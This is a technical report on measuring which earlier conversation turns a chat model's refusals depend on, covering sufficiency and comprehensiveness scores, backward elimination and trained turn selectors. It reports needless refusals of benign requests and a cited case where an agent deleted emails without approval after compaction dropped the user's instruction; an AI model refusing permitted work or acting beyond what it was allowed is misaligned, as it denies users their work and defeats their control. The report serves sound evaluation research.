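# Identifying which earlier conversation context a language model's refusals depend on

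## Refusals that depend on what was said earlier

A chat assistant built on a large language model often refuses a request because of the request alone. It will refuse a plain request for bomb-making instructions in almost any conversation, for example. Other refusals depend on earlier messages. An assistant asked which foods are toxic to dogs will normally list chocolate, grapes and onions, but it probably won't if the user has recently said they want to make a neighbour's dog ill. Researchers have several methods for finding the earlier messages that such a refusal depends on. They borrowed most of these from work on other kinds of model output, and the methods rest on different ideas of what "depends" means.

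A chat model keeps no memory of the chat between messages. Each time the user writes something, the software around the model joins all the earlier messages and replies in order, marks who wrote each one, adds the new message at the end, and feeds in the whole text, which is why earlier messages can affect the reply. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents the reply, in slightly simplified notation, as M(H ⊕ u), where M is the model, H is the history so far, u is the new user message, and ⊕ joins the two. If H changes and u doesn't, the model still has a different input, so a different reply is not a malfunction. The reply comes with no record of which part of H made the difference.

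In this report, a turn is one user message and the assistant's reply to it. The final request is the last user message, which the model refuses or answers. It doesn't count as a turn, and it stays the same while the earlier turns vary. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested each final request in four situations: with nothing before it, after a larger request of the same kind, after an easy warm-up question, and after an unrelated request that the model would probably refuse. The experiment used 60 requests and ten repeats of each situation per model. Because the final request was sent verbatim each time, with no connecting text, any difference in refusals between situations has to come from the earlier turns or from chance.

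### Why the responsible turn matters

Needless refusals are the most obvious reason to identify which earlier context a refusal depends on. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) wrote 30 scenarios, such as a civilisation whose people have magical powers, each with 20 questions that are harmless inside the scenario but often not outside it. DeepSeek-R1, the most compliant of the four models they tested, complied fully 70% of the time over the first five questions and 56% over all 20. Yuan and colleagues attribute the decline to replies that drift and then serve as context for later replies. But from the second question on, the model received only the new question and up to four of its own latest replies, so the loss of the text that set up the scenario could also explain the decline. Researchers would need to test individual turns to tell whether the model refused more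 because of a turn that remained in the context or because of one that was dropped.

A model can also refuse needlessly at the first message and keep refusing. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) uses conversations that open with a request that looks harmful but has a benign purpose. In some, the user then explains the purpose, and in others the user only rephrases or pushes back. If a model still refuses after the explanation, its developer would want to know whether the cause is the wording of the first request or the model's own earlier refusal.

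A model can refuse correctly for the wrong reason. If it refuses the dog question because the word "toxic" appears in it, it gets the dangerous case right but will also turn away worried dog owners. To check for this, a tester has to make a counterfactual edit, which changes one fact in an earlier turn and keeps the rest of the conversation the same. *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark for models that take both text and images, includes a matched safe version of its conversations in which one earlier fact about the user's task is different. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), also for models that take images, puts more weight on grading the finished reply. On dialogues with a harmful intention, the grader reads all three turns together and gives low marks both for helping with the harmful goal and for blanket refusals with no useful explanation. A well-founded refusal therefore scores well, but the grade can't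 show which turn the refusal depended on.

Models can take in only a limited amount of text, so many systems compact a long session when it nears the limit. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the software sends the whole history to the model with a fixed instruction to summarise it, then replaces the history with the summary. If the summary leaves out the turn that a refusal depended on, the model may no longer refuse.

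Wang and colleagues asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until the user approved. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had dropped the user's instruction. Restating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13. Across their wider set of tests, the compaction methods kept only 17% of such instructions on average. These tests involved user instructions rather than refusals, so the numbers don't carry over directly. Still, an auditor who knows which turn a refusal depends on can check whether the summary kept it. Compression can also affect refusals in ways other than losing content. Nguyen and Lin found in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*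 (2026) that refusal rates fell in several models when an encoder turned a harmful request itself into compact vectors.

### Counting refusals

All of this requires measuring how often a model refuses, and a single reply is not a reliable measure. Models pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, twenty times each across four temperatures. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got more than one kind of reply. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the majority of the twenty replies 92.5% of the time. This fell to 90.3% when the comparison was limited to the five replies at the highest temperature.

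Those were single messages with no earlier conversation. The noise is probably worse for refusals that depend on context, since Larsen also found that replies were least stable on the requests that a model was more likely to answer. If a model refuses a request after one conversation history and answers it after another, its replies may well become similarly unstable as turns are added or removed. With ten replies per condition, the estimated refusal rate has a standard error of about 0.16 when the true rate is one half.

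A judge, which can be a person, another model or a fixed rule, also has to label each reply. Two judges can differ a good deal. Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the same label to 89.1% of the replies that Larsen showed to both, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62. (Kappa is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would produce, and 1 when they always agree.) A single judge can also label identical replies differently. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five word-for-word identical replies to each of 154 requests, and the Claude judge gave mixed labels for nine of those requests.

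Partial refusals cause much of the difficulty in labeling replies. Larsen's judges labeled each reply as a refusal, as compliance, or as a middle category for limited information with caveats. On Llama 3.1 8B, the Llama judge labeled 83.1% of replies as refusals and 10.9% as partial, so the refusal rate is 83% or 94% depending on whether partial replies count as refusals. This choice also affects how stable the labels are. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of requests changed label at least once with three labels, compared with 17.8% when partial replies counted as compliance and 11.4% when they counted as refusals. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) uses a finer scale, on which a reply provides none of what the user asked for, a substitute that the assistant chose, part of what the user asked for, or essentially all of it. Either approach can work for comparing histories, as long as the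 tester fixes the rule before looking at the data and applies it to every condition.

Each refusal also needs a label for its reason. A model may decline because a request is dangerous or because it lacks the information to answer. The two kinds of reply can look alike, and a plain count of refusals doesn't distinguish them. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) encountered this problem in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, a study of models that answer from retrieved documents. They gave five models 346 harmful questions with no documents, with a document that contained the answer, with documents on the same topic, and with random harmless documents. Refusals for lack of information generally became more common as the documents became less relevant to the question. On one question about causing fatal car accidents, Phi-4 declined without documents on the ground that the request was dangerous. Given random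 documents about gardening, it declined because the answer wasn't in them.

The same thing can happen when a tester removes turns from a conversation. Suppose the final request is "how much of that would it take?" Without the earlier turns, "that" has no clear referent, and the model may decline to guess. If it does, the refusal rate stays high and the removed turns look irrelevant, even though removing them also removed the original reason for refusing.

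Indira Saravanan and Fraser had Claude Sonnet 4.6 sort refusals by reason, then checked 100 of its labels by hand. The model agreed with one human annotator 84% of the time and with the other 85% (kappa 0.71 and 0.73), while the two humans agreed with each other 92% of the time (kappa 0.86). Nearly all the disagreements between the model and the humans were about whether a reply was a refusal at all. For example, Phi-4 would apologize for lacking the documents and then give an informative answer. The labels concern retrieved documents rather than earlier turns, but a judge of conversations will see similar replies. Judge errors partly cancel in a comparison of two histories if they are equally common under both, but not if one history produces more of these hedged replies. Removing context seems likely to have that effect.

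Measuring a model's internal activity doesn't obviously avoid this problem. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the model's activity on requests it refuses with its activity on near-identical requests it answers. The difference in activity pointed in largely the same direction for safety refusals as for refusals due to lack of knowledge. At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in six models (1 would mean identical directions), although the two kinds of refusal differed more in later layers. A general refusal signal could therefore be strong for either reason.

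Where a tester can read the model's probabilities, there is a cheaper measure than repeated sampling. Take an opening that refuses, such as "I can't help with that", and an opening that complies, such as "Here is a list". The margin is

log p(refusing opening) − log p(complying opening),

with both probabilities computed after the same history and final request. A positive margin means that the refusing opening is the likelier of the two. The margin can register a small effect that leaves the refusal rate stuck near 0 or 1, and it needs no judge. Its weakness is that it stops at the first few words. Phi-4's apologies followed by answers would count towards refusal. The rubric in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* has a separate entry for the reverse case, a reply that starts to deliver the content and only then declines. The result also depends on which two openings the tester picked. It makes sense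 as a supplement to counted refusals, and a poor substitute for them.

### How often earlier turns change the reply

Tannenbaum (2026), in *Beyond the Final Prompt*, tested how earlier turns affect a model's answers in ordinary conversations. He took 90 conversations from a commercial collection and 90 from PRISM, a public dataset. GPT-5.4 mini answered the last user message in each conversation with all the earlier turns, with none of them, and with a summary of them in at most 160 words. The model that wrote the summary never saw the last message, so it couldn't tailor the summary to it. GPT-5.5 then judged, without knowing which answer was which, whether the answers differed in ways that could change what the user does next. Differences in wording, tone or detail didn't count.

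| Comparison with the full conversation | Share of conversations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Last message alone: any material change | 44.7% | 33.8–56.1% |
| Last message alone: recommendation or conclusion changed | 26.7% | 17.0–36.9% |
| Last message alone: clarification or refusal changed | 14.4% | 8.0–22.0% |
| Last message alone: compliance with a constraint changed | 10.6% | 5.3–17.0% |
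| Last message plus summary: any material change | 30.8% | 20.2–42.1% |

The judge scored how fully each answer satisfied the request, from 0 to 4. Compared with answers given the full conversation, answers scored an average of 0.49 points lower with no history and 0.01 points lower with the summary. Almost a third of the answers with the summary were still materially different, so a summary that preserves average quality can still change a particular reply.

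The 14.4% figure is the closest to a measure of refusals, but it combines changed refusals with changed clarifying questions. The model had instructions to ask a question when essential information was missing, so it would naturally ask one if it saw only "which one is better?" Tannenbaum also excluded conversations about dangerous wrongdoing, self-harm, explicit sexual content and high-stakes medical, legal or financial matters, where most safety refusals would occur. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how often earlier turns cause or remove a safety refusal, and that rate could be higher or lower.

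The experiment also collected only one answer per condition. Some pairs of answers would have differed even if the model had received the same input twice, and we can't tell how many without a repeat of the full conversation. The judge was fairly consistent. When it judged 48 cases again with the answers in a different order, it gave the same verdict on the main comparison 91.7% of the time. The experiment probably does show that a final message taken out of its conversation is often a different task. It can't identify which earlier turn mattered, because it compares the full conversation only with no earlier context or with a summary.

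### Two measures and an example

Let N be the set of all earlier turns and S any subset of it. The refusal rate v(S) is the share of sampled replies that are refusals when the prompt contains only the turns in S, in their original order, followed by the final request. The rate with all earlier turns included is v(N), and the baseline rate, with none included, is v(none). If the baseline is close to v(N), the final request is enough to cause the refusal by itself, and no earlier turn is responsible.

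Two differences between these rates come up constantly. The sufficiency gap tells how much of the refusal rate is lost when only S remains:

sufficiency gap of S = v(N) − v(S)

A gap near zero means that the turns in S reproduce the refusal without the others. Comprehensiveness tells how much is lost when S alone goes:

comprehensiveness of S = v(N) − v(N without S)

A large value means that the model stops refusing when those turns are removed. Either number can be negative. For example, if a late turn explains a benign purpose and the model accepts the explanation, the model may refuse more often when given only the turns before it than when given the whole conversation.

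The example used throughout is invented, as are its refusal rates. In turn 1, a user says they want to make a neighbour's dog ill. Turn 2 is unrelated, and in turn 3 the user repeats the wish. In the final request, the user asks which foods are toxic to dogs. The refusal rates are v(none) = 0.02, v(1) = 0.95, v(3) = 0.93 and v(1,3) = 0.97. Turn 2 never changes the rate, so v(N) is also 0.97.

| Turns in S | v(S) | v(N without S) | Sufficiency gap | Comprehensiveness |
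|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| {1} | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| {2} | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| {3} | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| {1,3} | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.95 |

For {1}, the sufficiency gap is 0.97 − 0.95 = 0.02, so turn 1 alone reproduces nearly all of the refusals. Its comprehensiveness is only 0.97 − 0.93 = 0.04, because turn 3 still triggers most refusals after turn 1 is removed. For {1,3}, the sufficiency gap is 0.97 − 0.97 = 0 and the comprehensiveness is 0.97 − 0.02 = 0.95.

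Treating the harmless turn 2 as having no effect is an idealisation. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the mere presence of ordinary earlier context, with nothing about safety in it, makes agents behave more safely. In a real conversation, then, v(2) might not equal v(none), and part of the difference between v(N) and the baseline could come from having any earlier conversation at all. Running the final request after unrelated turns, as well as after none, would show how large that part is.

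Refusal rates measured in a real experiment would also be estimates. With 100 replies per condition, the standard error on the difference between 0.97 and 0.95 is about 0.03, larger than the difference itself. Reducing the standard error to 0.01, half the difference, would take roughly 770 replies per condition. Ten replies per condition would be enough to show the drop from 0.97 to 0.02 when turns 1 and 3 are both removed.

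## The view that a refusal is explained by the context sufficient to reproduce it

Suppose a model refuses at the end of a thirty-turn conversation, and refuses just as often when given only turn 4 and the final request. On one view, turn 4 explains the refusal because including that turn with the request is enough to reproduce it. This view is appealing largely for practical reasons. A reviewer has one earlier turn to read instead of the whole conversation, and anyone who doubts the explanation can rerun the model on that turn and the final request and count the refusals. An outside auditor can do both through an ordinary paid interface, without access to the model's internals.

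Rerunning the model also guards against explanations that merely sound right. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) tested a neural network on beer reviews in which a person had marked the sentences about aroma. When the network was given only those sentences, it often no longer predicted the good aroma rating it had predicted from the full review. Someone reading a transcript could similarly pick out a turn that sounds alarming but had no effect on the model.

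Testing for sufficiency also works well when context is repeated. In the dog example, a tester who removed turns one at a time might conclude that none of them matters, because either turn 1 or turn 3 is enough to produce the refusal without the other. Showing the model one turn at a time identifies both.

There is also direct evidence from refusals, though it concerns phrases within single prompts rather than turns. In *DDOR*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched refused prompts for a minimal fragment that triggers a refusal by itself. In a question about how to kill a Python process, the fragment was "kill", and the model answered once "terminate" replaced it. On benchmarks of needless refusals, rewriting the fragments cut refusals by 69% on average. They also built new harmless prompts around the fragments, which raised the average refusal rate by 19% over existing benchmarks. These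 results are stronger evidence than a successful rerun because they show that changing a fragment often removes the refusal and that moving it elsewhere can cause a new one.

### From bug reports to language models

Zhou and colleagues took their search method, delta debugging, from software testing. According to *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020), it began with bug reports for the Mozilla browser, which often included long web pages or lists of user actions that had little to do with the crash. Delta debugging deletes part of the input, reruns the program, and keeps the deletion if the crash still happens. It ends with a 1-minimal input, which still causes the crash but would not if any single element were removed. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) uses ddmin, Zeller and Hildebrandt's version of the method, to shorten prompts that contain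 worked examples.

Carter and colleagues developed a similar idea for machine-learning models. Their sufficient input subset is a minimal set S of input features for which

f(x_S) ≥ τ

Here x_S is the input with everything outside S masked, f is the model's score for a decision, and τ is the score at which it makes that decision. For refusals, v(S) replaces f(x_S), and the tester must choose τ, perhaps 0.9. Carter and colleagues masked a feature by substituting its average value. With a conversation, the tester can leave a turn out instead.

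If the score reaches τ even with everything masked (for refusals, if v(none) reaches τ), the method returns no subset. Carter and colleagues regard such a decision as a kind of default that is hard to attribute to anything in the input.

The method can also find several subsets that don't overlap. After finding one, it sets those features aside and searches the rest, stopping when the remaining features together no longer reach the threshold τ. One beer review contained three separate sets of words that were each enough for a positive aroma prediction. Words that sufficed for one network typically didn't suffice for another trained on the same task. A turn that reproduces a refusal in one chat model therefore needs retesting on another, and probably on the next version of the same model.

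DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, made sufficiency one of a pair of scores. ERASER is a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the passages that support the right answer. A method that picks out the same passages gives plausible explanations, but the model may have used something else. DeYoung and colleagues therefore proposed two tests of whether the selected passages influenced the model:

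comprehensiveness = m(x)_j − m(x \ r)_j

sufficiency = m(x)_j − m(r)_j

In these formulas, x is the full text, r is the selected passage, and x \ r is the text without it. The term m(·)_j is the probability the model gives to class j, the class it predicted from the full text. If j is refusal and the refusal rate replaces the probability, the formulas become comprehensiveness and the sufficiency gap, with the same signs. ERASER's name for the second score is confusing because a low "sufficiency" score means the passage is sufficient.

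The sufficiency score can be negative. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, DeYoung and colleagues tested words chosen by LIME, which scores words by altering the text and recording how the output changes. The average sufficiency score was −0.079, so the model was, on average, more confident with the chosen words than with the full text. ERASER treats lower scores as better, which is questionable for refusals because a very negative score means the model refuses much more often with the selected context than with the full conversation. For example, if a model refuses 60% of the time in the full conversation and 95% of the time with turn 1 alone, turn 1 scores −0.35.

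A low score is also hard to interpret without a comparison. On FEVER, a dataset of factual claims, words chosen using the model's attention weights scored 0.122, the same as words chosen at random. Words chosen using LIME scored 0.014. The equivalent check for a conversation would be to test random sets of turns of the same size. None of the ERASER results involve refusals, so they don't show how well these methods would rank turns in a chat.

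### How closely the subset must match

A tester also has to decide what counts as reproducing the refusal. Chowdhury and Manocha (2026), in *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, faced the same choice with reasoning traces, the written steps that a model produces before its answer. They define a minimal core as the smallest set of steps that preserves the model's behaviour, and they use two standards of preservation. The weaker one requires only the same final answer. The stricter one requires the probabilities of the possible answers to stay close to what they were with the full trace:

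D(p_S, p_N) ≤ ε

where p_S and p_N are the probabilities with the steps in S and with all steps, D is a measure of the distance between them, and ε is the tolerance. The cores kept 54% of the steps on average under the weaker standard. Under the stricter standard, they kept 61% with a looser tolerance and 66% with a tighter one.

For refusals, the weaker standard might require only that the model refuses more often than not, both with S and with the full conversation. In the dog example, {1} and {3} pass easily, but so would a subset with a refusal rate of 0.55. For the stricter standard, if every reply is either a refusal or an answer, one common measure of distance is |v(N) − v(S)|, the absolute value of the sufficiency gap. With a tolerance of 0.05, {1} and {3} both pass. At 0.03, {1} passes but {3} does not, and at 0.01 both fail, which leaves {1,3} as the smallest sufficient subset.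 The explanation of the refusal therefore depends on the tolerance the tester chooses. Counting refusals separately by reason would make the standard stricter still, because a subset that kept the refusal rate but changed the reason would fail.

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) gives a general definition of the tolerance. A set of features S is ε-sufficient if the model's average output, when the features in S keep their values and the others vary at random, is within ε of its output on the original input. With a conversation, a tester could keep the turns in S, replace the others with turns from unrelated chats, and average the refusal rate over many such replacements. This takes more work than leaving the other turns out, but it keeps the conversation at its original length.

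The same work calls S ε-super-sufficient if S and every set containing it are ε-sufficient. For refusals, a tester can then add back any of the other turns and the refusal rate will stay within ε of v(N). With turns simply left out and ε = 0.05, {1} and {3} are both super-sufficient in the dog example. Adding turn 2 to {1} leaves the rate at 0.95, and adding turn 3, with or without turn 2, raises it to 0.97.

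A subset can be sufficient without being super-sufficient. In another invented conversation, the user says in turn 1 that they want to make a neighbour's dog ill. In turn 2 they say that this was a line from their novel, and in turn 3 that it was a question from a veterinary exam. The model accepts either explanation alone but refuses when it sees both, because they contradict each other.

| Turns shown | Refusal rate |
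|---|---|
| none | 0.02 |
| {1} | 0.95 |
| {2} | 0.02 |
| {3} | 0.02 |
| {1,2} | 0.20 |
| {1,3} | 0.15 |
| {2,3} | 0.05 |
| {1,2,3} | 0.92 |

Turn 1 alone produces a refusal rate within 0.03 of the full conversation's, so it is ε-sufficient at ε = 0.05. It isn't super-sufficient, because adding turn 2 lowers the rate to 0.20. A tester who reran only turn 1 would miss the contradiction. This is one way a subset can reproduce a refusal without including everything the model relied on.

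Super-sufficiency also constrains what removing turns can do. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* calls a set ε-necessary if removing it brings the output within ε of the baseline, and proves that a super-sufficient set and an ε-necessary set must overlap if ε is less than half the distance between the original output and the baseline. Suppose S is a super-sufficient set of turns and T shares no turns with it. Removing T leaves S in place, so the refusal rate stays within ε of v(N). If T were also ε-necessary, that same rate would be within ε of v(none), so v(N) and v(none) would differ by at most 2ε, which contradicts the condition on ε.

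In the dog example they differ by 0.95, far more than 2 × 0.05. Since {1} and {3} are both super-sufficient, removing turns can bring the refusal rate down to the baseline only if both turn 1 and turn 3 are removed. Showing turns alone and adding others back can therefore reveal which turns a tester would have to remove.

### Backward elimination

The usual way to find a sufficient subset is to start with every turn and remove them one at a time. In Chowdhury and Manocha's version, each round tries every possible single removal. Among the removals that keep the subset sufficient, the procedure makes the one that does the least harm, and it stops when no removal is acceptable. With τ = 0.9, the dog example takes three rounds:

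1. The subset is {1,2,3}. Removing turn 1 would give a refusal rate of 0.93, removing turn 2 would give 0.97, and removing turn 3 would give 0.95. All three are acceptable, and turn 2 goes because its removal costs nothing.
2. The subset is {1,3}. Removing turn 1 would give 0.93 and removing turn 3 would give 0.95, so turn 3 goes.
3. The subset is {1}. Removing turn 1 would give 0.02, so the procedure stops and returns {1}.

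A simpler procedure goes through the turns from first to last and removes each one if the rate stays above τ without it. It removes turn 1, because the rate is still 0.93, and then turn 2, but it keeps turn 3 and returns {3}. Going from last to first, it would return {1}. Both results meet the standard, since each subset suffices and neither can be made smaller, so which turn the tester blames depends on the order of removal.

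The rule of doing the least harm doesn't reliably choose between {1} and {3}. It selects {1} because of the difference between 0.95 and 0.93, which is much too small to detect with ten replies per subset. Repeating the procedure could easily return {3}.

After returning {1}, Carter and colleagues' search for further subsets would set turn 1 aside, find that turns 2 and 3 together still reach 0.93, and return {3} as well. Carter and colleagues show that their method recovers every such subset when the model's score is the maximum of separate scores for non-overlapping groups of features, which works much like a logical OR. The dog example is close to this case. However, the method can miss subsets that overlap. If a refusal needed turn 1 together with either turn 2 or turn 3, setting {1,2} aside would leave only turn 3, so the search would not find {1,3}.

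A conversation of n turns has 2ⁿ subsets, which quickly becomes too many to check, so testers use backward elimination. They measure v(N), then try at most n removals in the first round, n − 1 in the second, and so on, for a maximum of 1 + n(n + 1)/2 refusal rates.

| Earlier turns | Rates needed for every subset | Most rates needed for backward elimination |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 56 |
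| 20 | 1,048,576 | 211 |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | 466 |

If each refusal rate is estimated from 100 replies, backward elimination on 20 turns takes up to 21,100 model calls, while testing every subset takes about 105 million. Even 21,100 calls is a lot for one refusal, which is a reason to train a selector that can choose turns without a new search each time.

The search that takes less computation doesn't always find the smallest subset. In the conversation with the novel and the exam, removing any single turn lowers the rate to 0.20 or less, so Chowdhury and Manocha's procedure would stop immediately and return all three turns, although turn 1 alone reaches 0.95. Carter and colleagues avoid this problem by continuing to remove the least damaging feature after the score falls below τ. When no features are left, they add them back in reverse order until the score reaches τ again. In this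 conversation, their method would remove turn 3, then turn 2, then turn 1, and return {1} because adding back turn 1 gives a rate of 0.95. It can still miss the smallest subset if it removes a turn in that subset too early.

Random variation in the replies is a bigger problem for a search than for a single test, because each round gives an insufficient subset another chance to pass by luck. If the true refusal rate is 0.8, a sample of ten replies will contain at least nine refusals 38% of the time. Chowdhury and Manocha report that their cores kept the original answer in 86% of cases, even though their procedure accepts only removals that preserve it. Variation between runs may explain some of the other 14%. A tester can guard against lucky passes by sampling fresh replies for the final subset.

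Still, redundancy in a long text doesn't fully explain the search's results. When Chowdhury and Manocha removed 40% of the steps at random, the answer stayed the same 57% of the time, compared with 84% when backward elimination chose which steps to remove. The same comparison would be useful for refusals, with whole turns removed instead of reasoning steps.

### Which conversations the claim covers

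An auditor may want to know which turns decide refusals across all the conversations a system could receive, not just one. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, studies this question for decision systems in general. Simas calls a set of inputs sufficient if any two admitted cases that agree on those inputs get the same decision. Which sets are minimal therefore depends on which cases the auditor admits.

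If every user in a log of conversations who states a harmful wish in turn 1 repeats it in turn 3, and nobody else mentions it, either turn is enough to tell the refused conversations from the answered ones, so {1} and {3} are both minimal. If the auditor also admits conversations in which only one of the two turns contains the wish, and the model refuses those as well, then one harmless turn no longer guarantees an answer, and the only minimal set is {1,3}. Simas proves that there is always a single smallest set when the auditor admits every combination of inputs. It contains exactly the inputs that can change the decision in some case while the others stay fixed.

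Simas tested a classifier of handwritten digits that divides each image into 16 blocks. On 510 distinct test inputs, 11 blocks were enough to preserve every prediction, and five different sets of that size worked. When Simas allowed all combinations of block values, the minimum rose to 15 blocks and only one set worked. Some of the added combinations don't look like plausible handwriting, and the same problem can arise with conversations. For example, splicing turns together at random can produce a conversation in which the assistant thanks the user for an explanation the user never gave. An auditor who includes such conversations may find that a turn matters only in conversations that would never happen. But relying on logs may cause the auditor to miss a dependence that would appear with a new kind of user.

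Simas treats the explanation of a single decision as a separate problem, and the dog example shows why. Admitting mixed histories doesn't break the tie between {1} and {3}, because either turn is still enough for the refusal in that conversation. But if a tester requires turn 1 to produce a refusal whatever the other turns contain, {1} stops being sufficient once the tester admits a history in which the user convincingly explains the wish away. A sufficient subset would then also have to include the turns where that explanation could have appeared, to show that it didn't.

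## Training a selector to choose the relevant turns

Backward elimination on a conversation of 20 turns can take 21,100 model calls, and the next conversation can take as many again. A tester can instead do most of the computation once, by training a selector. This is a second model, usually much smaller, that reads a conversation and picks the turns to keep. After training on many conversations, it can process a new one in a single pass.

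No published study appears to have trained a selector to choose the earlier turns that a model's refusals depend on. The method described here adapts work on product reviews, images and unsafe conversations, replacing the original targets with refusal rates. It should carry over fairly directly, but nobody has shown that it picks the right turns for refusals.

### One round of training

1. A scorer reads the earlier turns and the final request, and gives each turn i a probability pᵢ of staying in.
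2. A random draw turns these probabilities into a mask. Turn i stays with probability pᵢ and otherwise goes. The turns that stay form the subset S.
3. The chat model answers the final request with only the turns in S before it. Its weights are frozen, meaning that training never changes them.
4. The tester compares the refusal rate v(S) with v(N) and adds a charge for every turn in S.
5. An update to the scorer makes cheap masks more likely and expensive ones less likely.

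Over many conversations, this minimises the average of

(v(N) − v(S))² + λ|S|

where |S| is the number of turns kept and λ is the charge per turn. The first term is the square of the sufficiency gap, so a subset that produces too many refusals costs as much as one that produces too few. In the dog example with λ = 0.1, the cheapest choice is {1}.

| Turns kept | Squared gap | Charge for turns | Total |
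|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.9025 | 0.0 | 0.9025 |
| {1} | 0.0004 | 0.1 | 0.1004 |
| {2} | 0.9025 | 0.1 | 1.0025 |
| {3} | 0.0016 | 0.1 | 0.1016 |
| {1,3} | 0.0000 | 0.2 | 0.2000 |
| {1,2,3} | 0.0000 | 0.3 | 0.3000 |

The penalty λ serves the same purpose as the threshold or tolerance in a search. If λ were below 0.0004, {1,3} would have a lower total loss than {1}, and if it were above 0.9021, keeping no turns would have the lowest total loss.

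The tester can only estimate v(S) from sampled replies, and this can distort the squared gap. Suppose v(N) is 0.5 and the tester samples one reply per mask. The reply counts as 1 if it refuses and 0 if it doesn't, so the squared gap is always 0.25 and the scorer learns nothing about which turns matter. Averaging ten replies helps, but sampling error still inflates the loss for subsets with middling refusal rates. A better estimate multiplies the gaps from two separate batches of replies, since the batches' errors cancel on average.

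As with any removal of turns, the tester should count only refusals given for the original reason. A mask can easily hide the assistant's previous reply when the correct response to the next message depends on content found only there. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) calls such messages referential.

A fixed rule, such as keeping the last two turns, would take much less compute than a trained scorer, but position may not be enough to identify the relevant turns. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaced single assistant replies with neutral text and found that later performance could improve, get worse or stay the same, in a pattern that recency didn't explain. The study measured task performance rather than refusals, and it did not train a selector.

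Another easy option is to prompt a language model to pick the turns. *Pull* (2026) does this for ordinary answers. The selector picks from an index with one line per turn, and a separate model then answers from the turns picked. The prompt requires the selector to pick something unless the information is absent. That rule would be bad for refusals, because the right choice is often to pick no turns.

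### Gradients through a yes-or-no choice

Neural networks normally learn from gradients, which measure how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. A mask makes this difficult because each turn is either in the prompt or out of it, so a tiny change to pᵢ usually changes neither the mask nor the loss.

Policy gradients, also known as REINFORCE, avoid this by working on the probability of each mask. If q(S) is the probability of drawing S, the average cost is Σ cost(S) q(S). Its gradient is Σ cost(S) ∇q(S), and because ∇q(S) = q(S) ∇log q(S), this equals

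the average over sampled masks of cost(S) × ∇log q(S)

The tester can therefore sample a few masks, run the chat model on each, and multiply each mask's loss by the gradient of log q(S), where q(S) is the scorer's probability of keeping the set of turns S. If the scorer draws each turn independently, keeping turn i with probability pᵢ, the gradient with respect to that turn's log-odds is 1 − pᵢ if the turn was kept and −pᵢ if it was removed. A mask with a high loss makes the scorer less likely to keep the same turns next time. Subtracting a typical loss from each mask's loss makes the updates less noisy without changing their average.

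Suppose all three turns in the dog example start with a 0.5 probability of being kept. The average loss is 0.20 when turn 1 is kept and 0.55 when it is removed, and the figures for turn 3 are nearly identical. For turn 2, the average loss is 0.43 when it is kept and 0.33 when it is removed. Training therefore raises the probabilities of turns 1 and 3 and lowers that of turn 2. Once turn 1's probability passes about 0.89, keeping turn 3 adds more to the average loss than it removes, so turn 3's probability starts to fall. The same holds with the two turns swapped. Since the losses for {1} and {3} differ by only 0.0012, the selector will report only one of the two turns, and which one will depend largely on chance.

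*MIRAGE* (2026) uses nearly the same procedure with a language model, but it selects reasoning perspectives rather than turns. Its selector samples a yes or no for each perspective, and a fixed model answers the question once from each selected perspective. The reward is 1 if the majority answer is correct and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty proportional to the share of perspectives used.

The main alternative is to soften the mask during training. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, used a relaxation called the Concrete or Gumbel-softmax distribution. It replaces a hard choice of one feature with weights

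Cᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + Gᵢ)/t) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + Gⱼ)/t)

Here the pᵢ add up to 1 across features, each Gᵢ is random noise, and t is a temperature. When t is low, one weight is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0, but all the weights still change smoothly with the pᵢ. To choose up to k features, Chen and colleagues draw k sets of weights and multiply each feature by the largest weight it received.

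Chen and colleagues say that this gives less noisy gradients than REINFORCE in practice, but it is awkward for a chat model because a turn with a weight of 0.7 can't be written as text. The tester would have to scale the vectors that represent the turn's words, which requires access to the model's internals and produces inputs unlike any the model saw in training. Policy gradients need only the model's replies, so an outside auditor can use them through a paid interface.

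### When training pays off

Suppose a tester trains on 5,000 conversations and tries 20 masks on each, with ten replies per mask. That takes a million calls, and measuring v(N) from 100 replies per conversation adds another 500,000. In the worst case, backward elimination would need about the same 1.5 million calls for only 71 conversations of 20 turns. Training a selector would therefore save many calls for an auditor with thousands of refusals to explain, but running the search makes more sense for a single disputed refusal. The tester would still want to check each of the selector's choices with 200 calls, 100 using the chosen turns and 100 using the full conversation.

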